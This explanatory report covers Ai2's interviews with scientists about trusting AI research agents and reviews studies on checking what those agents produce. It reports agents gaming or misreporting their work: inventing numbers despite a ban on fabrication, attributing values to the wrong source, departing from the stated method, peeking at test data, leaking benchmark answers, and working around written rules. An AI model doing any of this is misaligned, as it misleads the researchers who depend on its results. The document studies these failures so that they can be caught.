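# Ai2's interviews with 17 scientists on the limits of AI research agents

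## What Ai2 asked 17 scientists, and what the study can show

An AI research agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as literature search and code execution, to carry out multi-step research tasks with some autonomy. On 25 November 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle non-profit that builds open AI models and tools for scientists, published *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, an account of interviews with 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences. The scientists discussed where they would welcome an agent's help, what might go wrong, and what they would need before trusting one with their own studies.

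The main result is that the scientists wanted more than a correct answer from an agent. They also wanted to see how it had reached the answer, to protect sensitive information, to recognise bias, and to know which person would vouch for the finding. EconoTimes reported in *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026) that the interviews yielded no single boundary for acceptable use across scientific tasks.

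### How an agent produces a literature review

Most research agents run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that learns from very large amounts of text. *AI Agents*, a University of Virginia lecture, sorts the ways a scientist can use the same LLM by how autonomous they are. A chatbot asked for papers on a subject replies without iterating or using tools. A copilot handles subtasks that the scientist picks, such as writing a piece of code or summarising a paper. An autonomous agent plans a research strategy, runs experiments on a computer or through laboratory automation, analyses the results, changes its approach in response and writes a report, all with little human oversight.

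A literature review illustrates the steps well because it requires no laboratory and many scientists have to write one. Ai2 offers these reviews through Asta, its collection of research agents and tools. Ai2's guide for new users uses the example question "What are some non-linear user interfaces for interacting with LLMs?" The researcher selects the report function and types the question. The software searches an index of papers in computer science, medicine, environmental science and biology, which Ai2 updates every week. An LLM then receives the question and excerpts from the papers found, and writes a report from them. The researcher gets a summary with citations in the text, links to the papers, and excerpts to check the claims against. Asta also has a separate function for finding papers, which searches in several steps. It rewrites the query, follows citations from one paper to another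 and gives a reason for including each result.

An error at any stage can be invisible in the finished report. The search may miss the one paper that contradicts the rest. An excerpt may stop just before a caveat. The model may turn a result about one group of patients into a claim about patients in general. *Open-sourcing AstaBrief, the fast report-generation model in Asta* (Wiggers, 2026) describes this kind of error as quietly broadening a study's conclusions. A careful reader who opens every link can catch the missing caveat and the broadened claim, but the links won't reveal a paper that the search missed.

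The way Ai2 trained its report-writing model illustrates that asymmetry. According to the model's documentation, *AstaBrief-8B*, the developers gathered real questions from users and obtained two reports on each. Two other LLMs judged which report was better, and the developers kept only the pairs on which both agreed. They also checked the judges against human preferences and found 95% agreement. This is a sensible way to teach a model to write better reports, but it gives the model little information about evidence missing from both reports in a pair.

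### Ai2, Asta and responsible conduct of research

Ai2 launched Asta in August 2025 with functions for finding papers, summarising literature and, for selected partners, analysing data. In the launch announcement, *Asta* (2025), Ai2 promised tools that would assist scientists, not replace them, and introduced AstaBench, a set of benchmarks for research agents. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. AstaBench contained more than 2,400 problems in literature understanding, coding, data analysis and complete research projects. Ai2 tested 57 agents, and only 18 could handle every benchmark. An experimental Asta agent came first with 53.0%, about ten points ahead of a general-purpose agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5. Those scores are more than a year old and a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026.

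AstaBench reports accuracy and the cost of reaching it. An agent could do well on both even if it opened a folder without permission or used a different statistical method from the one the researcher had asked for. Many scientists would consider either a serious failing under the norms known as responsible conduct of research.

Responsible conduct of research means following shared norms for honest, careful and ethical research. Some norms apply in every field, such as the rule against inventing data, but many depend on the field. A social scientist who interviews victims of violence has duties of confidentiality that a geologist rarely has, and a chemist works within limits on temperature and toxicity that don't apply to a historian. The US National Institutes of Health requires its grantees to undergo training in these norms, and major journals have required authors to register their hypotheses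 in advance, disclose conflicts of interest or deposit their data and code as a condition of publication. Ai2 stresses that fields have such norms because of things scientists did in the past, and that the norms cover the effects of research as well as its methods.

In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Pennock (2026) argues that gains in speed should not reduce accountability, transparency, reproducibility or rigour, and that the human scientist remains responsible for upholding them even when an agent does the work. Ai2 starts from the same premise. A scientist who delegates a literature review to an agent still has to find out whether it overlooked conflicting evidence, and one who delegates a data analysis still has to know which files the agent read and whether anyone can reproduce the result.

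### Why Ai2 ran the interviews

The study grew out of Ai2's efforts to evaluate the safety of its own models. As the institute focused more on science, it found that much of the safety work on scientific applications concerned catastrophic risks in areas such as biology and nuclear physics. Such an evaluation might test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. That is important to test, but a model could pass and still leave every inconvenient study out of a review of reading interventions in primary schools. Ai2 wanted a way to assess whether agents follow the ordinary standards of the fields in which scientists use them.

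Ai2 describes the gap fairly, though other researchers have begun to work on it. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* covers a benchmark by the materials scientists Anoop Krishnan, Kevin Jablonka and their colleagues that examines both how agents approach a problem and what they conclude. Krishnan says the systems stick to a hypothesis or plan even when there is clear evidence against it. In *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker describes agents that looked at test data during training and chose easier benchmarks over representative ones. The speaker calls the validity of AI-generated science an under-explored subject. *Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists* (2026) directly addresses research integrity.

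Ai2 interviewed scientists in several areas to learn how they would steer the development of agents to reflect the responsibilities of their own fields. AI researchers already know that peeking at test data is wrong in machine learning, but they are much less likely to know what an anthropologist owes to the people described in field notes.

### The interviews

The 17 participants came from a network of researchers established through earlier survey work. EconoTimes describes them as US researchers. They included an anthropologist, a political scientist and at least one biologist. The group covered the natural, applied and social sciences, with an average of fewer than six people per area, and each area contains dozens of disciplines.

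Ai2 asked the scientists where they would welcome help from agents, what could go wrong, and what safeguards they would need. According to EconoTimes, the participants spoke both about tools they already used and about more autonomous systems they expected to see. A scientist who has caught a chatbot misreporting a paper is giving evidence about that chatbot, while one who worries that a future agent will leak patient records is making a forecast. That forecast may be very well informed, and such a leak can be worth designing safeguards against whether or not any agent has yet caused one.

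The wording of the questions also limits what the study can show. The interviewers asked what could go wrong, so the answers show which worries came up and the reasons people gave for them, but not whether scientists are, on balance, worried about agents. Many of the participants liked the idea of handing over time-consuming work such as processing large datasets, writing code and repetitive administration.

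Reducing interview transcripts to a short list of themes takes a good deal of judgement. *VITAL* (2026), a study of how to validate AI agents in drug development, describes one way to do it in unusual detail. One of its researchers interviewed 18 experts by video call between January and March 2026, for 30 to 45 minutes each. The team assigned passages of the transcripts to topics such as risk, autonomy, transparency and traceability, which it had derived beforehand from the study's aims. It then arranged the material in a matrix of participants and topics, and looked for recurring patterns and points where participants differed. Themes found this way reflect both what the participants said and what the researchers were looking for. The same is probably true of Ai2's grouping, and a different team with the same 17 interviews might have merged two of the five dimensions or found a sixth.

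### Three findings and five dimensions of trust

Ai2 identified five dimensions of scientific trust across the interviews: validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. This finding has received the most attention, and the later parts of the study rely on it.

Validation means checking that a result is right and that a sound method produced it. Both checks are necessary because an agent can reach a true conclusion through a faulty analysis, and the next analysis of the same kind may give a wrong answer. Privacy means protecting sensitive information, from study participants' identities to a colleague's unpublished manuscript. It includes keeping an agent within its authorised scope, meaning the files, data and actions that the researcher has permitted it to use. Objectivity is freedom from bias in which evidence an agent finds, selects and reports. Accountability requires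 an identified person who verifies a finding and answers for it afterwards. Transparency is the ability to see how the agent got to its result: which sources it read, which it skipped, what it ran and what it changed.

Even if every sentence in the literature review from Asta is correct, the review could still fail on the other counts. The researcher may have pasted in a confidential grant proposal to give the agent context. The search may have favoured studies that agree with the wording of the question, and reached the right conclusion only because those studies happened to be right. The agent may have kept no record of its searches, so a sceptical reviewer cannot repeat them. And if the researcher has not read the cited papers, it is hard to see who could defend the review when a colleague objects.

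The five dimensions also depend on one another. Validation needs transparency because people cannot check a method they cannot see, and someone who can neither see nor check it can be accountable only in name. Privacy sometimes conflicts with transparency. A complete record of everything an agent read makes the work easier to inspect, but the record becomes sensitive if the agent read medical files. The five terms are therefore better suited to sorting problems than to scoring agents, at least until somebody decides how much of one is worth giving up for another.

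Ai2 concludes that scientists should help decide which tasks agents take on, how the agents operate and how developers evaluate them. This builds on its point about trust. If a technically correct result can still be unusable because the agent strayed into confidential data, somebody has to define what counts as straying, and the people who know the data are best placed to do so. Ai2 proposes to build tests of agents along these lines with scientists' help.

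One of the institute's own projects offers some practical support for this. Ai2's *The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (2026) reports on a collaboration with cancer researchers who used AutoDiscovery, a system that searches data for surprising hypotheses. Some of its hypotheses were statistically surprising but made little biological or clinical sense, and the system became much more useful after the researchers applied their own knowledge. This is a single project described by its developers, and it concerns the quality of ideas more than the norms of research, but it illustrates how a measure that looks reasonable to a developer can miss what a specialist cares about.

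On the future of science, interviewees were divided between excitement about the progress AI might bring and what Ai2 calls existential concern about the role of human scientists. They proposed training in the use of AI and saw developing and enforcing guidelines as a critical and timely challenge.

### What 17 interviews can establish

Ai2 presented the study as exploratory. According to EconoTimes, it was neither a survey of scientific opinion nor a test of particular agents. In an interview, a scientist can raise a problem that the study's designers had never considered and explain where it comes from, whereas a questionnaire measures agreement with statements its designers thought of beforehand. EconoTimes mentions a political scientist who feared that limits on what AI systems may discuss would obstruct research into political violence. A developer who thinks of such limits only as a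 safety feature might well not have included that concern in a questionnaire.

If one in five scientists would raise a certain concern when asked, the chance that at least one of 17 randomly chosen scientists would raise it is 1 − 0.8<sup>17</sup>, or about 98%. The chance is 83% for a concern that one in ten would raise and 58% for one that one in twenty would. Seventeen interviews will therefore probably turn up the common concerns but will miss a fair number of rare ones, including some that matter a great deal in a small field.

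Measuring how common a concern is requires far more than 17 people. If nine of the 17 (53%) had raised the same point, and the 17 were a random sample, the usual 95% confidence interval for the share of all scientists who would raise it would run from about 31% to 74%. Either a minority or a large majority might share the concern. With 600 respondents, the margin would shrink to about four percentage points either way. The 17 were not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is greater than this calculation allows for.

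Larger studies can supply numbers of this kind. Liao and colleagues surveyed 816 researchers in a 2024 study, and 81% had already used LLMs in some part of their work, mostly for preparing papers, according to the summary in *Conversational AI as a Catalyst for Informal Learning* (2025). In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, nearly half of whom reported using some form of AI every day. Respondents estimated that AI saved them almost seven hours a week, and they also reported substantial demand for checking its output. That demand is consistent with Ai2's interviews and shows that the need for verification extends beyond 17 people, but the survey does not show exactly what scientists want to verify or why.

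Recruitment is the most obvious weakness. Ai2's sample consists of scientists who belonged to a network that grew out of earlier survey work and who agreed to talk about AI agents. People with strong feelings about agents, for or against, seem more likely to agree than people who have barely thought about them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which interviewed and surveyed software practitioners about the permissions they give to agents, acknowledges a similar problem with its own participants. It adds that interviewees may misremember their experiences.

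People's behaviour can also differ from what they say in an interview. Several of Ai2's participants described checking AI-generated answers against the original publications. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied behaviour directly, using more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists using ChatGPT. On average, these scientists followed up on the output after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request called for greater scientific expertise. The two findings are compatible, because the chat log doesn't show whether a scientist opened the cited paper in another window, and a follow-up message may be a request for clearer wording. Still, the logs are a reason not to assume that a careful interviewee's account describes the typical working day. Ai2's *How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools?* (2026), which draws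 on more than 258,000 real queries, found that researchers' habits often differed from what developers, including Ai2's own team, had expected.

*How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026) instead observed researchers as they thought aloud while using AI in the early stages of a project. Their trust in the tools was fragile. They built it gradually by checking the logic of the output, and they limited it to lower-stakes tasks. The study concludes that no single way of establishing trust will suit all of science, because each discipline has its own norms. If that is right, Ai2's five dimensions may apply across fields while the requirements within each dimension differ, and a handful of people per area is too few to identify those requirements.

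The study is further limited by its United States sample. Laws on personal data, the workings of ethics committees and the expectations of funders vary between countries, so the interviews may have missed concerns that would be obvious elsewhere. RAND's *AI in research*, which introduces a planned national survey of UK researchers, offers some reassurance. It lists concerns about reliability, transparency, privacy and bias that correspond closely to Ai2's dimensions, and it describes the research community as divided over acceptable use. It also mentions unequal access to resources and the environmental footprint of AI, which do not fit comfortably under any of Ai2's five headings.

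EconoTimes notes that the study does not say when the interviews took place. This matters because agents have improved so quickly that a complaint about invented references or clumsy code could be accurate when made but outdated a year later. Concerns about who is responsible for a result, or about an agent's access to confidential files, remain relevant for longer because a more capable agent does not resolve them. They may even become more pressing as people hand over longer tasks and check fewer of the steps.

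Ai2 has a stake in the findings because it builds the kind of system it asked about. On 1 December 2026, six days after publishing the interviews, it released another one, an open agent for extended literature and web research, described in *Introducing DR Tulu 2*. Ai2 says it does not exist to make profits, which removes one motive for slanting the results, but it still has a reputation and a programme to defend. When it launched Asta in 2025, it was already advertising transparency, traceable citations and tools that leave scientists in charge, and the interviews have now produced a list of demands that open tools are well placed to meet. Ai2 may have understood scientists correctly from the beginning, or its researchers may have heard what they had been saying themselves, and 17 conversations are not enough to tell which. The study does include some evidence that doesn't suit a maker of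 agents, such as an early-career biologist who deliberately limited the use of AI while learning skills to pass on to future students.

Many of the larger datasets have the same difficulty. Google and Google DeepMind researchers led the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, and the study of ChatGPT messages comes from authors affiliated with OpenAI. *How Are Academic Scientists Using AI in Teaching and Research?* is a survey from outside the industry, by CSTEPS, a research centre at Arizona State University. It covers a nationally representative sample of 232 science and engineering faculty at US universities, and its subject is generative AI in general.

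## Checking an agent's results and methods

Some scientists told Ai2 that they compare AI-generated answers with the original papers. They worry that a confident response may contain a subtle inaccuracy, and readers can't tell from the prose which sentence is wrong. Participants in *From Overload to Insights* (2026), a study of an agent that helps scientists analyse complex data, similarly followed the linked references in the agent's output to check whether the cited material supported its advice.

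This routine works for published claims. When an agent analyses a researcher's own data, the researcher has no original to compare the resulting number with. They must check whether the number is right, whether the agent followed the requested method, and whether someone else can reproduce the result.

An agent can get the right result without following the method it was given, and it can follow the method without making its work reproducible. Suppose an ecologist asks an agent to estimate the yearly decline of a bird population from twenty years of counts, using a model that corrects for the weather on each survey day. The agent reports a decline of 3% a year. That figure may be wrong because the agent misread a column. It may be right even though the agent dropped the weather correction, if the weather made little difference in those years. Or the agent may have done the analysis properly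 but not recorded which version of the data it used, so a colleague who repeats the work gets 2.4% and can't tell why. A reproducible result can also be wrong, since a script with a mistake will give the same wrong number every time.

### Invented numbers and misplaced ones

*Research-Native by Construction* (2026), in which the IdeaHorizon team describes its platform for research agents, cites two figures about other agents. On one benchmark, 80% of agent runs produced fabricated or invalid experimental results. In a study of more than 25,000 runs, agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces (step-by-step logs of runs). Both figures appear in the original papers, but they rest on much smaller samples than the citation suggests.

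The 80% figure comes from *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 201 open-ended machine-learning tasks. The researchers tested experimental work on only ten of the tasks, with a single agent. The agent was Claude Code running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that is now long out of date. In eight of the ten tasks, it reported results based on synthetic or placeholder data. The researchers picked tasks that suited the test, and even if the ten had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 44% to 97%.

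Execution logs showed that after hitting a runtime error or a missing piece of software, the agent would make up plausible numbers, even when its instructions explicitly forbade fabrication. Human reviewers, who mostly read the finished paper, caught some of these cases because the numbers looked odd. In one, the paper reported a score of 0.65 for random sampling, which should have scored about 0.5. An LLM judge that could inspect the code and logs caught more.

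In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied much newer agents and found a different main problem, which was numbers attributed to the wrong source. They used the released files of *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark by Kim and colleagues in which nine agents each wrote follow-up papers to 15 recent studies in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. An LLM judge audited the 135 submissions for research integrity, and only 21 passed. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried to trace 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Of these, 45 were not results, and 158 could be traced to the right source. Another 47 existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and the remaining six were not in the files. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, they estimated that misattribution accounted for 81% of the unsupported numbers.

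One paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but in the files that value belonged to the baseline. Another reported an overhead multiplier of 1.57, but the only match was a log line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. In other cases, an agent presented a standard deviation as a mean, or the result of one run as the average of three.

The two studies used different tasks and definitions, so they don't show that agents fabricated numbers in 2025 and merely misfiled them in 2026. The 2026 sample is also modest and comes from one benchmark. Its two annotators belonged to the research team, though they worked without seeing each other's labels and agreed on 94% of the claims they both labelled. The six missing numbers may not have been invented, since an agent may compute a value and never save it. Still, a careful reader should do more than search the agent's files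 for a suspicious number, because that test accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers in the samples.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that asks where a number came from. It first finds every value in the result files that rounds to the number in the paper. It then compares the words around the number in the paper with the words that label the value in the file, such as a column heading. If C is the set of words around the claim and E the set of words around the file entry, the score is

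|C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|).

Shared words raise the score, and long, generic labels lower it. The checker then repeats the search with up to ten slightly altered values as decoys. It certifies the claim only if the score is at least 0.12 and the original value outscores every decoy. For example, an entropy of 0.8749 passed because a file held 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". A reported result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries but failed because the best match was a configuration setting.

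Of the 85 claims the checker certified, 78 were traceable. But it certified only about a quarter of all claims, and most of the rest were traceable too, so a failure to certify is only a reason to look again. The researchers also gave the same evidence to an LLM, Claude Opus 5.5, which accepted nearly all the traceable numbers but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. The two methods worked best together. Among the claims the team had kept out of all tuning, both methods accepted the same 52, and 51 of those were traceable.

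### Whether the agent followed the method

The same benchmark provides fairly direct evidence on method, because its judge checked each submission against many separate criteria. Agents failed 52% of the checks on whether their code matched the paper's description, and 27% of the checks on whether they had followed the method they stated in advance. One paper reported 400 training epochs when the logs recorded 320, and another reported ten random seeds when the agent had used nine. Cruder cheating was rare. Agents failed only about 1% of the checks for results written directly into the code.

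Averages hide large differences between agents. OpenAI's astra-6 failed none of the checks on whether the code matched the paper, Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28%, and six other agents failed between 56% and 84%. The results also depend on the judge, which was officially an OpenAI model. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions, it passed 12, while the official judge had passed six. Both judges still found the fewest failures in the OpenAI agents' work.

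An agent can also reach the expected answer without using the data it was supposed to analyse. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested for this by giving agents, including some running on Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5, a question with the original data, then with the decisive evidence removed, then with it reversed. An agent that relies on the data should decline to answer when the evidence is gone and change its answer when the evidence is reversed. With the evidence removed, agents said in only 35% of runs that the data could not settle the question, and in 84% of those runs they gave the expected answer anyway. They both recognised the gap and withheld the expected answer in only about 6% of runs. With the evidence reversed, agents followed it in 61% of runs. In 30%, they kept their original answer and the benchmark still gave them credit.

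One plausible explanation is that the models had already learned the published findings in training, or could guess them from background knowledge. That would do little harm on a question with a known answer, but it would be a serious problem in new research, because the agent would be presenting what the field already believes as a finding from the data. Comparing the answer with the literature, as Ai2's interviewees do, could make the problem worse by confirming the answer.

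The 68% figure for ignored evidence, a related failing, comes from the group behind the benchmark that Science News covered. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight domains, from molecular simulation to identifying unknown compounds. They measured ignored evidence on a sample of 626 traces. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in each trace as hypotheses, tests, evidence and so on, and linked steps wherever one used another. In 68% of the traces, the agent collected at least some evidence that it never used, so the figure doesn't measure how much of their evidence agents ignored.

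The rate of unused evidence may overstate the problem. The labelling model was instructed to leave out a link whenever it was uncertain, and a missing link makes evidence look unused. The rate was highest, at 82%, in routine workflows, where the agents did best, and lowest, at 60%, in tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the three models, had a rate of 81%, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120B. It also made more tool calls, and an agent that gathers more evidence has more to leave unused. Some of that evidence is routine output, such as a directory listing, and not using it further is hardly a failure of scientific reasoning.

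Individual traces are more persuasive. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule from its spectra. It proposed an isopropyl ester, simulated the spectrum and found a signal for six hydrogen atoms where the experiment showed three. It concluded that the compound was not an isopropyl ester. Two messages later, it attributed the discrepancy to the simulation and submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer. A chemist who saw only that answer would not know that the agent had earlier ruled it out.

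*Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) documents a similar case in particle physics, where agents had to find a timing measure that distinguishes kinds of particle. The researchers planted a false statement about electrons in one agent's instructions. The agent checked the statement against the data and correctly rejected it. It then chose its own measure and defended it with three claims that contradicted its own tables. An agent that is careful at one step evidently may not be careful at the next, so a spot check of a single step is weak evidence about the others.

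Researchers can prevent some of these failures by checking the method before the agent starts. In *From Overload to Insights*, the agent presented an implementation plan that scientists could review, which mattered because the code it then wrote would directly affect their results. IdeaHorizon's platform goes further and won't start an experiment until the agent has recorded its plan in a file it can't change unnoticed. The software then compares the experiment's settings with that plan. The team added such barriers after finding that agents under pressure would restate a written rule and then work around it. Barriers can also backfire. An earlier version required a numerical threshold for refuting a hypothesis, and an agent working on a historical question with nothing to measure made one up, declaring that a 20-year gap would count as refutation.

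### Agents that check by running the code

The strongest evidence in agents' favour comes from an experiment in which they checked one another's work. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the experiment, which Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues reported in a preprint. For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories shared a preprint server, wrote 936 studies and reviewed each other's work. They also kept a ledger of the source file for each of the 1.92 million numbers they reported. When agents used those files to check headline findings by recomputing them, they reproduced every claim they tested.

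That result seems to conflict with the misattributed numbers in *Into the Unknown*, but the ledger may explain much of the difference. An agent that has to record the source of each number as it writes is less likely to attribute it to the wrong experiment. The audits were also narrower than a full replication. Recomputing an average from saved output can reveal a copying error, but not whether the original experiment was sound.

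Reading the code exposed unsound experiments. One laboratory founded a journal with agents as referees. During an interruption, the journal's agent editor examined the code of three submissions and found a serious flaw in each within 15 minutes. In one, the program meant to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. In another, the prompt supplied the functions that the model was meant to discover. In the third, the script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Soon after the editor's warning, another agent inspected its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it and withdrew it. Without the leak, the submission's accuracy dropped from 91.7% to 64.6%.

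Agents that reviewed only the text did far worse. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because the corrected papers openly discussed the limitation, so they could barely tell a repaired study from a broken one. Their criticisms were still worth checking. A guest editor turned 276 of them into scripts and ran these on the deposited data. Of the 156 criticisms that the referees had called major, 77 overturned the headline conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. A scientist who asks an agent to review a colleague's manuscript should therefore supply the code and data if possible, and ask the agent to run the code on the data.

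Even when code runs correctly, its results can be misinterpreted. Of 552 abstracts reporting null results, 68% presented the lack of a statistically significant effect as proof that there was no effect, which is a basic statistical mistake. Many of the agents also ran on the same families of models and had the same blind spots, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent laboratories. Most of the experiments studied small language models, so the agents could check every result on a computer, which soil scientists and anthropologists can't do.

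An agent given the same task twice may take a different route and reach a different conclusion. Ríos-García and colleagues found that in tasks requiring hypotheses, the probability that four independent attempts would all succeed was below 10%. A colleague who wants to reproduce a result therefore needs the code and data the agent used, not just the original prompt.

### Why checking costs more in some fields

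An agent's work is easiest to check in mathematics. If the agent writes a proof in a formal language, a program called a proof checker can test each step against the rules of logic, usually in far less time than a person would need to read the argument. The length of the proof and the reliability of the agent hardly matter. A mathematician still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the intended claim, but that may involve reading one page instead of a hundred.

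A biology experiment has none of these advantages. If an agent predicts that a compound will slow the growth of a certain tumour cell, testing the prediction means growing the cells, treating them, measuring them and repeating the procedure, which can take weeks. If the compound does nothing, the prediction may be wrong, but the dose may also have been too low or the cells in poor condition. If the compound works in the cells, it may still fail in a patient. Laboratory work also requires tacit knowledge, such as how to get a cell line to grow, according to a Google DeepMind essay on validation in science. A negative result from someone who lacks that knowledge is weak evidence against the agent's hypothesis.

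Computational research falls between these extremes, and IdeaHorizon has measured how long careful checking takes there. In one 131-minute round of a physics study, simulations took 26 minutes and the rest of the experimental work took 47. The agents then spent 27 minutes on checksums, audits and a package for reproducing the result, and another 30 on review, writing and coordination. Checking and administration thus took over 40% of the time, even though the problem had a known exact solution that would have made an error obvious. *Research-Native by Construction* argues that the value of this effort depends on how a wrong result would otherwise come to light. An exact solution exposes an error immediately, but in most problems the error would never come to light. The fields that most need a careful record are therefore often those where a mistake would otherwise go uncorrected for a long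 time.

The Google-led survey by Codreanu and colleagues suggests that these problems already affect how scientists work. Respondents said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. But they also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, substantial time spent verifying AI output and a shift towards safer questions. One would expect this if AI speeds up some steps of research and not others. For example, a laboratory that can test four ideas a month gains little from an agent that gives it fifty ideas instead of five, unless the agent also helps it choose the best four.

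The seven hours are the scientists' own estimate, and such estimates are easy to get wrong. People notice an afternoon saved on writing code more readily than the short periods they spend checking it. They also can't count the hours they will lose later to errors nobody has found yet.

### How many values to check

Checking everything an agent produces can take as long as doing the work by hand, so researchers often check only a sample. Suppose an agent has extracted a large table of values from published papers, and 2% of the values are wrong. The probability that n randomly chosen values are all correct is 0.98<sup>n</sup>, so a researcher who checks n values has a 1 − 0.98<sup>n</sup> chance of finding at least one error. Checking 50 values gives a 64% chance, and reaching a 95% chance requires checking 149 values.

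| Values checked | 1% of values wrong | 2% wrong | 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 64% | 92% |
| 100 | 63% | 87% | 99% |
| 149 | 78% | 95% | over 99% |
| 300 | 95% | over 99% | over 99% |

The more accurate the agent is, the more values the researcher has to check to find a mistake. Even if all 50 values in a sample are correct, the researcher can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 6%.

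How much time delegation saves after checking depends mainly on the size of the job, and it saves the most on large, repetitive ones. If finding a value in the original paper takes one minute, checking 149 takes about two and a half hours, more than a third of the weekly saving in the Google survey. At three minutes each, checking takes almost seven and a half hours and cancels the saving. But the number of values to check hardly grows with the size of the table. Extracting 5,000 values by hand at two minutes each would take a researcher 167 hours, and checking 149 of them would take a small fraction of that. In a table of 200 values, four of them wrong, the researcher would still have to check 105, more than half the table, for a 95% chance of finding an error.

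At a 2% error rate, the table of 5,000 values contains 100 wrong ones, and a sample of 149 will include about three of them. If those three share a cause, such as a journal that prints its columns in an unusual order, the researcher can look for the same problem elsewhere and correct it. If they don't, the researcher has to check the whole table or accept the remaining errors. A few scattered mistakes may hardly affect an average over thousands of measurements, but one misplaced decimal point in a table of drug doses could be dangerous.

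The calculation also assumes that the researcher recognises every error in the sample. That is optimistic if the errors resemble those that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found, where the number is real but belongs to something else. Suppose the researcher only checks that the number appears in the paper, and this catches one misattributed value in ten. The chance of finding an error among 149 values then falls from 95% to 26%, and getting back to 95% would take about 1,500 checks. It is much quicker to check fewer values and read the row label, column heading and caption each time.

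## Bias and missing evidence

Some of Ai2's interviewees worried that a tool might retrieve only the studies that support a hypothesis its user already favours. In a separate interview study, *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026), one researcher never relied on a single AI tool for fear of missing relevant studies. Another suspected that AI might systematically present animal results as more applicable to humans than the studies justified, a bias that only someone who knows the field would notice.

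Suppose 20 studies have tested whether a reading programme improves children's comprehension. Twelve support the claim and eight contradict it. An agent returns ten of them, nine supporting and one contradicting, so support looks like 90% when it is 60%. A researcher who opens all ten papers will find that they exist and that the agent described them accurately. This check won't reveal the bias, because it comes from the ten papers the agent left out.

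Bad luck is an unlikely explanation. If the agent had picked ten studies at random, it would have had about a 1% chance of getting nine or more supporting ones. A statistical synthesis would weigh the evidence better than a count of studies, since one large trial can outweigh several small ones, but a synthesis of the same ten papers would have the same bias.

The agent found 75% of the supporting studies and 12.5% of the contradicting ones. A researcher who knew those rates could undo the bias by counting each supporting study as 1/0.75, or 1.33 studies, and each contradicting one as 1/0.125, or eight. The nine supporting studies it found would then count as 12 and the one contradicting study as eight, which matches the true balance. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, built a correction on this principle. It records how likely the agent was to open each document,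 gives more weight to the less likely ones and adds predictions for those left unopened. On 200 medical review questions, it estimated the overall direction of the evidence with 9% less error than a plain average of what the agent had read. With a publicly available research agent and a different set of questions, the error fell by 60%.

The method requires a list of all the candidate studies, so it suits audits better than everyday work, where nobody knows how many there are. It also can't correct for studies the agent could not open. If five of 20 studies were behind a paywall, and 12 of the other 15 supported the claim while three did not, the true level of support could be between 60% and 85%.

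A researcher who already knows of a few contradicting studies can do an easier check by leaving them out of the prompt and seeing whether the agent finds them. If the agent found contradicting studies 75% of the time, the same rate as supporting ones, it would miss all three of a set of three known papers only about 1.6% of the time, assuming the misses are independent.

### A hypothesis in the question

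The wording of a question can change the answer even when the evidence stays the same. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave eight LLMs abstracts of clinical trials and asked pairs of questions, such as whether a treatment works and whether it doesn't work. Two answers to the same positive question agreed on the direction of the evidence 76.2% of the time, compared with 72.0% for answers to a positive and a negative version. The effect was small, and most of the disagreement arose without any change of wording. The researchers supplied the documents, so the experiment didn't test whether wording also affects the search for evidence.

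Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, measured how a user's wrong suggestion affects an agent's search. They wrote small collections of fictional documents with known answers and had ten models search them. In some runs, the user suggested a wrong answer, said they were unsure and asked the agent to check. The table shows how many percentage points each result fell compared with runs in which the user suggested nothing. In the table, counter-evidence means documents that support the correct answer. The researchers excluded one of the ten models, Claude Fable 5, because too many of its responses were missing.

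| Model | Correct answers | Runs that retrieved counter-evidence | Runs that opened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
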